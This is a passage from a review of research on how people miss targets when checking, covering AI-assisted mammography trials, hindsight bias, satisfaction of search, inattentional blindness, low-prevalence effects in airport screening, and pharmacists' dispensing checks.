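| Detection rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference in detection rates was statistically significant. Because the false alarm rates were equal, the gain reflects better sensitivity (d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0), and it required less reading work. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hardest to see, the detection rate was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

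Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure.

AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. The researchers assigned the women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. For most of the extra cancers found with AI, there was therefore probably a similar cancer in the other group that nobody diagnosed during the follow-up. The next screening would find some of those, and some might never cause symptoms. If the two groups had equal numbers of cancers, the pairs of radiologists found only about 62% of the cancers in their group, rather than 73.8%. Chance may explain part of the gap.

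The trial compared whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending some images to two readers and others to one. Among 685,000 women screened between 1998 and 2006, older marking software was associated with more false alarms and no significant gain in cancers found.

Researchers can test directly whether software and people miss different cancers by running the software on old mammograms that radiologists had passed. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), two radiologists reviewed the screening images of women with interval cancers and checked whether the AI had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. A correct mark shows that the software could have helped if a radiologist had believed it. Chotai and colleagues describe a mammogram that a radiologist had called normal on a busy day.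 AI software then marked an area as 38% likely to be cancer, and a biopsy confirmed an aggressive tumour.

### Which missed cancers count as errors

In that case, radiologists also returned to the woman's mammogram from a year earlier and found small calcium deposits in the same area that nobody had reported. It is hard to say whether the earlier reader made an error, because people who know where a cancer appeared can see signs they would otherwise have missed, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

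In a 1993 study that Brady describes, radiologists looked at earlier mammograms of women in whom screening had later found cancer. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew what the later images had shown. In a study of lung cancer screening, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, in one case 53 months earlier.

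Researchers who review interval cancers try to limit this bias by sorting them into groups. Reviewers in the 2021 study called a cancer a "true negative" if they could not see it on the screening image, a "false negative" if the reader had missed or misinterpreted it, and "minimal signs" if it was visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. They looked at the screening image before the later one that showed the tumour. For *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer* (2014), Spanish radiologists followed the same order and recorded a provisional verdict before they saw where the cancer was.

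Using several blind reviewers is safer still, because a single reviewer may miss a visible cancer, as radiologists often do. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (2024), five radiologists separately read 110 screening examinations that had seemed normal, all from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. All five scored 53 of them as normal, so it would make little sense to blame the original reader for those. The other 57 needed discussion, because if only one of the five found an examination suspicious, that reader may have been lucky or may flag readily.

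A measure of how well people check should count a missed cancer as an error if blinded readers would often flag it among ordinary images. By that standard, the 41% from the 1993 study is a much better estimate of visible misses than the 75%. A miss can lower the detection rate without being legally negligent. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still fail to see something that the average radiologist would have found.

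The Dutch readers' detection rates are considerably higher if invisible cancers are excluded. Informed reviews elsewhere have found that 20 to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. If that holds for the 162 Dutch interval cancers, about 36 were visible, and the programme had roughly 740 cancers that someone could have found, instead of 866. Of those 740, one reader found 83% and two found 94%. The second reader caught about a third of all the cancers the first had missed, but about two thirds of the visible ones. These rates are somewhat too high if, as in Sweden, some slow-growing cancers went undiagnosed throughout the follow-up.

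## Overlooked second findings and unexpected objects

Radiologists sometimes miss an abnormality they would probably have found if the image had shown nothing else, or if someone had asked them a different question. Psychologists call the first kind of miss satisfaction of search, in which finding one target lowers the chance of finding another. The second kind is inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something plainly visible that isn't part of it.

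Satisfaction of search seems to be common in hospitals. Brady reports that Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre and attributed 22% of them to satisfaction of search. In one of Brady's examples, a radiologist reported tumours in the lungs and lymph nodes but missed one in the pancreas. The radiologist might have missed the pancreatic tumour anyway, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the first finding caused the miss.

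### The same target, alone and beside another

To test whether one finding hides another, researchers show people the same target with and without a second one. The radiology researcher Kevin Berbaum and colleagues set the standard design in 1990, when they took chest X-rays with a real abnormality and added a simulated lung nodule to copies of them. The two versions were otherwise identical, so if radiologists found the original abnormality less often in the copy, the nodule must have been responsible. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments that found this effect in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and in scans of patients with several injuries.

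Berbaum's group usually measured the effect with signal detection statistics rather than as a simple drop in the detection rate. In their early studies on film, radiologists detected fewer of the original abnormalities while their false alarm rate stayed the same. In later studies on digital images, both rates fell, which suggests the radiologists had become more reluctant to report anything. Researchers don't know why the pattern changed.

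University students show the same effect when they look for T shapes among L shapes, so it isn't limited to medicine. Two recent experiments give simple detection rates. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and others faint, in photographs of forests. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw only one version. The researchers tested 60 members of the public and, in a shorter session, 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023), 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students searched computer-generated mammograms for up to two lesions.

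| Target and searchers | Found when alone | Found when another target was present |
|---|---|---|
| Faint faces, members of the public | 58% | 48% |
| Faint faces, radiologists | 69% | 50% |
| Simulated breast lesions, both groups | 52% | 30% (after finding another) |

People found about 95% of the easy faces either way. In the mammogram study, experience did not change the size of the effect. But the experienced readers found no more lesions than the students, and both groups clicked on harmless spots in more than half of the images. The simulated images evidently made little use of the radiologists' skill, so the rates are a weak guide to performance on real mammograms.

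### How the calculation can exaggerate the effect

The bottom row of the table is also biased, because it counts only the lesion that a person did not find first. That lesion will tend to be the harder one to find, or the one the person happened to overlook at first. The second detection rate would therefore be lower even if finding one lesion had no effect on finding the other.

Becker and colleagues worked out in 2020 how large this bias should be. Let p be the chance of finding the target of interest, and let q be the share of cases in which the other target came first, among those where a person found both. If the targets don't affect each other, the detection rate after a first find should be

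pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The numerator counts cases in which the person finds the target after the other one, and the denominator also includes cases in which they never find it. For the faint faces, p was 58% and the easy face came first about 88% of the time, which gives an expected rate of 55%. The actual rate after finding an easy face was 46%. About three points of the apparent 12-point drop came from the calculation, and the other nine were real.

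The correction could be much larger for the mammograms. If all the lesions were equally hard to find, people would be equally likely to find either one first, so q would be one half. With p at 52%, they would then find only 35% of second lesions even without satisfaction of search. They found 30%, so the true effect might be closer to 6 points than 23. Adamo, Roque and colleagues compared each second lesion with the same lesion alone in an image, which removes some of the bias if certain lesions were harder to find than others. The true effect probably lies between the two figures.

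The calculated effect also depends on the baseline, because it compares how well people find a second target with how well they find a target when there is only one. In *Great expectations* (2021), two groups given slightly different instructions found both targets about equally often, 56% and 53% of the time, but their calculated effects still differed significantly.

Berbaum's original comparison avoids the selection problem because it doesn't depend on the order in which readers find things. For the same reason, it can't show that finding the nodule caused the miss. The nodule might interfere just by being there, and Adamo and colleagues say researchers still need to separate that possibility from the effect of finding it. They also list the results of four ways of calculating the effect from one set of laboratory data. All four results were statistically significant, but the standardised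 effect ranged from 0.93 to 1.63. The effect is real, then, but its published size depends a good deal on the method.

### Why one find hides another

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the oldest explanation, which radiologists proposed in the 1960s: a reader who has found something feels that the job is done and stops looking. A second explanation is that the first find uses up attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the image. A third is that finding one target makes people look for more of the same kind and so overlook anything different.

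In 1991, Berbaum's group timed radiologists to test for early stopping. The radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities when a nodule was present, but they spent just as long on the image. A later experiment tracked radiologists' eye movements and found that they looked at the original abnormality for as long as before. These results persuaded many researchers that early stopping was at most a minor cause of the misses.

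However, people can stop searching early without lowering their total time, because that total includes the time they spend examining and reporting their first find. In 2013, Berbaum's group separately timed how long readers spent on different parts of chest CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray images that each show a thin slice of the body. When a nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest, so their total time barely changed.

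Hollingworth and colleagues got a similar result by subtracting the time people spent answering questions about a face they had found. Members of the public who missed a lone faint face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up. When they found an easy face but missed a faint one in the same scene, they searched for only 12.8 seconds. With the answering time included, both kinds of trial lasted 16.9 seconds, so measuring only total time, as in 1991, would not have shown that people stopped searching early.

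People who kept searching for longer after finding an easy face also found more of the faint ones (r = 0.54) and showed a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect (r = −0.32). The second correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation between people. The experiment also did not control how long people searched, so those who searched longer may have done better for other reasons. Requiring some participants to continue for a fixed time after their first find would test more directly whether searching longer helps.

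Stopping sooner may have been sensible. A faint face appeared in a third of the scenes with an easy face and in half of the scenes without one, so participants who had found an easy face had less reason to keep looking, although nobody had told them these proportions. In an earlier laboratory study that Adamo and colleagues describe, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

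Stopping a search early can't explain why people miss things they have looked at. In a 1995 eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler laboratory displays, people had looked at about half of the second targets they missed. The difference may arise because a faint shadow in a lung is harder to recognize than a laboratory target such as the letter T.

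Laboratory experiments suggest that attention is part of the reason people miss a second target after finding a first. They are more likely to miss it if their eyes land on it within about a fifth to half a second of landing on the first. Clutter around a target makes it harder to find only when people have already found another. They miss fewer second targets if the first disappears from the display as soon as they find it, presumably because they no longer have to keep track of it.

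The evidence for a bias towards similar targets is more mixed. In a simulated baggage search, people missed the second item less often when it matched the first in colour or type, such as a gun and bullets. They still missed some when the two items were identical, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. In the mammogram study, students found 37% of second lesions of the same type as the first and 19% of those of the other type. Experienced readers found 29% and 30%. Adamo, Roque and colleagues suggest that experienced readers know that masses and calcium deposits can occur together, and so switch more easily between them.

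These explanations are compatible, because a reader could spend less time on the rest of an image and also take in less of what they see there.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

Satisfaction of search affects targets that people are looking for. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether people notice things they aren't looking for. Twenty-four radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task noticed the gorilla.

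People often look at ordinary targets, too, without reporting them. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a study of lung nodules that doctors missed. The doctors never looked at about 30% of the missed nodules, glanced briefly at another 25%, and looked for longer at the remaining 45%.

A radiologist who misses a gorilla in a scan might still notice an unexpected tumour, because ignoring irrelevant things is part of doing a task well.

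Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested this with 50 radiologists, who also searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan, from a real patient, showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether the scan had shown signs of either problem. Of the 50 radiologists, 33 (66%) had missed the tumour and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes. A larger share noticed each of these than noticed the gorilla, possibly because they were more relevant to the radiologists' work.

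The researchers then gave the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a short list of possible abnormalities and asked them to tick those they saw. Only one (3%) missed the tumour, so it was easy to see for people who had it in mind. Three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. A list makes guessing easier, and these radiologists took part online and had only two scans to read, but none of these differences is likely to explain a fall in the tumour miss rate from 66% to 3%.

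Radiologists reading brain scans also missed less when they knew what to look for. In a study summarised in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), radiologists who read the scans of 60 patients in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

But directing radiologists' attention doesn't always change what they find. In another study in the same review, researchers gave radiologists abdominal scans and described the people scanned as either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the donated organ more thoroughly, but they didn't find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities than of the other organ's. They found only 44% of the abnormalities overall. Radiologists routinely check a whole scan for unexpected problems,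 and coming across some during the session may have reminded them to do so.

### An odd sentence in a report

The same kind of failure occurs with text. In *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), 90 physicians had 12 minutes to read four radiology reports, write down any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. The researchers had inserted a stray sentence into the body of one report, between remarks about the patient's bones. For 46 physicians, it was a line from a normal eye examination, stating that the pupils reacted to light. For the other 44, it was a warning from the television series *Doctor Who* not to blink.

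Overall, 48% of the physicians noticed the stray sentence. The rate was 75% for the television quotation and 22% for the eye examination. One physician who noticed the sentence wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department about it.

The 22% may be too low. Kates and colleagues did not ask directly whether anyone had seen something odd, and a physician asked to list abnormalities had little reason to mention a normal finding. This would affect the eye examination more than the quotation. The difference between the two still fits what proofreading studies found about errors of meaning. The sentence about pupils is correct English, sounds medical and describes something harmless, so a reader can tell that it is out of place only by asking why a report about bones mentions pupils. In a real report, such a sentence might mean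 that someone had mixed up two patients' records.

### How often medical staff notice the unexpected

Hults and colleagues found 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine. The share of people who noticed the unexpected item varied enormously:

| Participants and task | Unexpected item | Noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| 699 anaesthetists and trainees reviewing patient cases | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 5% |
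| 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules | Gorilla in a CT scan | 17% |
| 142 people watching a simulated resuscitation | Disconnected oxygen supply | 24% |
| 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules | Breast tumour | 34% |
| 77 medical students and anaesthetists watching a simulated operation | Patient's head moving | 66% |
| 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules | Swollen lymph nodes | 70% |

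No single rate can summarise these results, because they depend largely on what the item is, where it is and how demanding the main task is. In one experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture. Of those counting the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed a stitch in the centre.

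Tools that help with the main task can make unexpected things harder to notice. In another experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a loose screw and a misplaced nerve. Those who saw outlines of the anatomy on the camera image steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary view.

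Experience doesn't reliably help people notice unexpected objects or second findings. Neither years of experience nor specialising in chest images predicted which radiologists would notice the breast tumour. Experts were slightly more likely than beginners to notice the disconnected oxygen supply (30% and 20%), but students noticed the patient's moving head twice as often as anaesthetists did (83% and 42%). *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Most of the medical studies were too small to establish whether experience helps.

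Hults and colleagues doubt that all of these failures are true inattentional blindness, which requires that people have no reason to expect the item. Anaesthetists watching a patient know that something may go wrong, and someone who has noticed one odd thing may start looking for others. The distinction makes no difference to a patient with an undetected tumour, but it matters when choosing a remedy. People with better sustained attention miss fewer second targets, so a hospital might reduce those misses by selecting staff for sustained attention or training them in it. However, no standard measure of mental ability strongly predicts who will notice something truly unexpected.

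### Checklists and second searches

Checklists have not reduced satisfaction of search. Berbaum's group had radiologists work through a checklist while reading, silently in one experiment and aloud in another, and neither version changed how often they missed second abnormalities. Chotai and colleagues still recommend checklists to radiologists who read mammograms, to guard against distraction in general. That may be sound advice, but the experiments give little reason to expect checklists to help with second findings.

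Other aids have done no better. According to Adamo and colleagues, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in one experiment. Injected dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, caused radiologists to miss more second findings, possibly because it drew their attention away from the rest of the image. Asking radiologists to describe their search aloud did help. The researchers, who had asked them to do this only to learn how the errors arose, suspect that it made people search more deliberately.

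A second search can find a missed target if the first target has been removed. In a laboratory experiment, people stopped searching as soon as they found one target, and a few displays later they saw the same display without it. They then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. The nearest equivalent for a document would be to correct the errors found so far and read the corrected copy later. That wouldn't help with errors the reader can't recognise.

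Another possibility is to tell people where to look again. People are poor at remembering where they have looked. In one experiment described by Wu and Wolfe, their recollections were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. An eye tracker can record where they looked. Radiologists performed better when researchers showed them the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything, though feedback about gaze has been less useful in other settings. Making radiologists look at every part of an image would be wasteful, because experts learn which parts they can skip. In one study, radiologists' searches covered 26% of the lung tissue but 75% of the nodules.

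A list of things to look for can greatly reduce inattentional blindness, as it seems to have done with the breast tumour. Berbaum's radiologists were already looking for every kind of abnormality, which may be why a checklist didn't help them. The radiologists in the first experiment by Williams and colleagues were looking only for nodules, so a list that mentioned breast tumours would have changed their task. But somebody has to think of the right items in advance. Just knowing about inattentional blindness doesn't seem to protect people from it.

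Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or a different goal. The two breast tumour experiments show how much that could matter. If two radiologists looked only for lung nodules, and each had an independent 66% chance of missing the tumour, both would miss it 44% of the time, whereas a single radiologist with the list missed it 3% of the time.

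## Searching for rare targets

The radiologists who overlooked the breast tumour had not been told to look for one. But even when people know what they are looking for, they miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most experiments on checking use material full of targets, whereas cancers in a screening programme and bombs in luggage are very rare, so detection rates in everyday work could be lower than the published ones.

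### From one image in two to one in a hundred

Radiologists were the first to ask whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, but a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew psychologists to the question. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. The volunteers could look at each display for as long as they liked, so a time limit doesn't explain the misses.

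Searchers seem to be affected by how rare each kind of target is, as well as by how often any target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game app whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had much less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

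Trained staff show the effect too. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar results for newly trained airport screeners and for specialists who examine cervical smears. In the most realistic test, described in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The mammograms carried invented names and birth dates, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one as a test. Nine months after this stage ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

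| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

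The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Varying prevalence alone would be impractical, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and few would agree to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed fewer cancers there. The nine radiologists described earlier read mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory, which supports that argument.

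The cancers were fairly subtle, and radiologists had originally passed some of the mammograms as normal, but the 30% is still within the 20 to 30% range that Wolfe cites for breast screening in general. Wolfe therefore suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the misses in screening, though this is a large extrapolation from one hospital and 50 cancers.

### More misses with the same d′

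An experiment by Fleck and Mitroff shows how people can miss more targets without becoming worse at recognising them. Ten young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The last two columns give their ability to tell displays with a tool from those without (d′) and their reluctance to report a tool (the criterion). Both are calculated from the published rates.

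| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The miss rate tripled while d′ stayed the same. The d′ values are less certain than their close match suggests, because each false alarm rate is based on only about four to seven errors.

It often makes sense to demand more evidence for rare things. If a searcher simply wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is

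c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half of the items are targets, and the searcher finds 84% of them. When 1% are targets, the best criterion is 2.3, and the searcher finds only about 10%. This formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be 0 again. People who screen for cancer or bombs should therefore be much readier to flag things than the basic formula implies, but rarity still seems to make them more reluctant.

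Rarity mainly affected the criterion in other experiments too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of about 50% and one of 30% or less. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d′ differed by 0.13, with an interval that included zero. Shifts in criterion tended to be larger in smaller studies, which suggests publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The true shift may therefore be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to be unimportant.

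A change in criterion only partly explains the mammogram results. The published rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers in the clinic at their false alarm rate of 20%, but they missed 30%. With so few cases, the difference in d′ could be due to chance, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

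### Giving up sooner

A stricter criterion in these calculations doesn't necessarily mean that people look at a target and reject it. Searchers have to judge each item they look at, and they also have to decide when to stop looking. A leading theory, which Caruso and colleagues describe, therefore has two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and how long the person searches before answering "nothing there". Rarity could affect both:

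1. After many displays without a target, the searcher comes to expect none.
2. The searcher answers "nothing there" sooner, having looked at fewer items.
3. If the searcher does look at a target, it has to be more convincing than before.

People who stop searching sooner tend to find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, so early stopping can look much like a stricter criterion for calling something a target. Eye tracking helps to tell the two apart. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, summarise earlier eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at one, they were more likely to reject it than if such targets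 were common. Both early stopping and a stricter criterion seem to matter, but early stopping probably causes more of the misses.

Fast, repetitive answers do not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, 98% of the simulated bags contained a target (summary quoted in Schneier 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). People raised more false alarms, as expected if they needed less evidence to answer "yes", but they did not rush their "yes" answers even though they gave them very often.

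Dewis and colleagues suggest instead that rare targets make the task boring, so people's minds wander. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and asked after a quarter of the displays whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Mind wandering may therefore cause many of the misses, but it can't explain why people answered "nothing there" faster when targets were rare, because it made them slower to give that answer.

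### Were the misses just slips of the finger?

Fleck and Mitroff thought many people in these experiments saw the rare target a moment after pressing the wrong key. To test this, they let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 27% | 10% |

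About 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. People without the correction key slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them of the mistake, so some of them evidently knew. After corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect on misses, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that it has no effect when people can correct themselves. This conclusion goes further than their data supports, because each of the ten people saw only 20 tools in the 2% condition, and the miss rate was still more than twice as high as in the 50% condition.

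Miss rates stayed fairly high when later experiments by Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, which suggests that haste is not the main cause. Fleck and Mitroff replied that watching one's own speed is a second task, and that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "nothing there".

Slower kinds of search provide a better test. Fleck and Mitroff did not expect hasty answers to matter in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cited a 2003 study by Gur and others that had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. The mammogram experiment later found a large increase in misses. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's measure of accuracy summarises performance over all possible criteria, so it would not reveal a shift in criterion. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, the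 readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift. Slips of the finger probably cause many misses in fast laboratory tasks, but they can't explain misses in which people never looked at the target.

### Does feedback make it worse?

In some experiments, people learn after every display whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted significantly more in studies with such feedback than in those without. They also describe recent experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

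Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. People seem to widen a vague category when they see few clear examples of it.

Proofreaders and auditors seldom learn straight away whether they have missed something, so experiments with feedback may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. These studies also used pictures rather than documents. The lower detection rates on cleaner pages at Distributed Proofreaders suggest that the effect extends to documents, but they could have other causes.

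### Planting targets to keep searchers alert

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the effect in 2007. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only method that worked was to insert bursts of displays with common targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, which is consistent with people using a looser criterion for reporting a target.

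Airport screeners may also benefit from such bursts. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes an experiment in which screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement lasted through the fifth, where the objects were rare again. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the fifth set came last.

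In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets work as well scattered through a task as they do in a single burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after each answer. The other students received a burst of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the detection rate for real targets by a similar amount, and neither significantly changed the false alarm rate.

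The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people had to look for both T and O but only one of the two appeared in the extra displays, they got no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, four fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, and the overall detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the more common planted target, not because they looked at more items before giving up. Similarly, planting misspellings in a document might help proofreaders find more misspellings but do little to help them find faulty reasoning, though these experiments did not test this.

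Many countries already require something similar at airports. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictitious guns or explosives into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and to send those who score poorly for more training. Becker and colleagues think the system might also directly improve the detection of real threats, though their results suggest it would do so only for threats that look like the projected ones.

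Several other remedies have failed. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet viewed made no difference. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall but left the prevalence effect as large as before. The effect disappeared when people were instructed to pick the item that looked most like the target, even if they thought there was no target. But it came back when researchers then asked them whether the chosen item really was a target.

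Inserting test cases takes up time that a hospital could spend on a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not detect more cancers with inserted test cases than when two people screened each image. Choosing better searchers is also difficult. In studies of more than 1,000 American airport screeners, described by See and colleagues, differences between individuals often mattered far more than anything the researchers changed. No test or group of tests they tried explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

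### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Articles on rare targets sometimes mention a far higher miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, says that baggage screeners miss up to 95% of targets. The figure comes from ABC News, which reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of roughly 80% in later tests.

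These failure rates are for whole checkpoints, not just for the people looking at X-ray images. Checkpoints also use metal detectors, body scanners and pat-downs, and an investigator can hide an object on the body, where the baggage screener would never see it. In one of the 2015 tests, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who then patted him down did not find the fake explosive taped to his back. Investigators may also choose hiding places they expect to work, which would make their objects harder to find than a knife a passenger forgot to take out of a bag.

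The reported figures don't include a false alarm rate, so they can't show whether the officers were bad at recognising threats or just reluctant to stop people. They also can't show how much the rarity of threats contributed to the misses, because there was no comparison with a checkpoint where threats were common.

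## Checking medicines before they reach the patient

Pharmacists, like airport screeners, search for something rare. In a hospital pharmacy, technicians fill many of the orders, and a pharmacist checks each one against the prescription before it goes to the ward. A nurse on the ward checks the medicine again before giving it to the patient. Many hospitals also want a second nurse to check high-risk drugs and any medicine for a child.

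### What pharmacists catch

In a study published in 2006, Jennifer Cina and colleagues observed technicians at an academic hospital filling 140,755 doses over seven months and found errors in 5,075 (3.6%). The pharmacists' routine check caught 4,016 of these errors, or 79%, according to *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency.

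The other 1,059 errors, or 0.75% of all doses, would have left the pharmacy. That is about five wrong doses a day in a pharmacy of that size. Of these missed errors, 249 could have harmed a patient, including 70 that were potentially serious and two that were potentially life-threatening. The summary can call dispensing "highly accurate" because the error rate was so low, but most of that accuracy came from the technicians, who filled 96.4% of the doses correctly before any pharmacist looked at them.

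The pharmacists may have done better with the most dangerous errors. A panel of physicians rated 26 dispensing errors, such as sending an adult-strength drug to a neonatal intensive care unit, as potentially life-threatening. If that count covers all the errors in the study, the pharmacists caught 24 of the 26, or 92%. With so few cases, the difference between 92% and 79% could be due to chance.

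In a later experiment at the University of Bath, pharmacists found a slightly larger share of planted errors. The experiment became known for a more alarming result, which The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014). The researchers gave 103 community pharmacists 25 minutes to check 50 real medicines against realistic prescriptions. The pharmacists didn't know that five of the medicines had the wrong label or the wrong contents.

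The headline counts pharmacists, so it doesn't give the share of errors they found. The 36 pharmacists with a perfect score found 180 errors, the 49 who missed one found 196, the 15 who missed two found 45, and the other three found one or two each. Together they found 424 to 427 of a possible 515 errors, or at most 83%. The last column below shows how the scores would be spread if every pharmacist had an 83% chance of finding each error.

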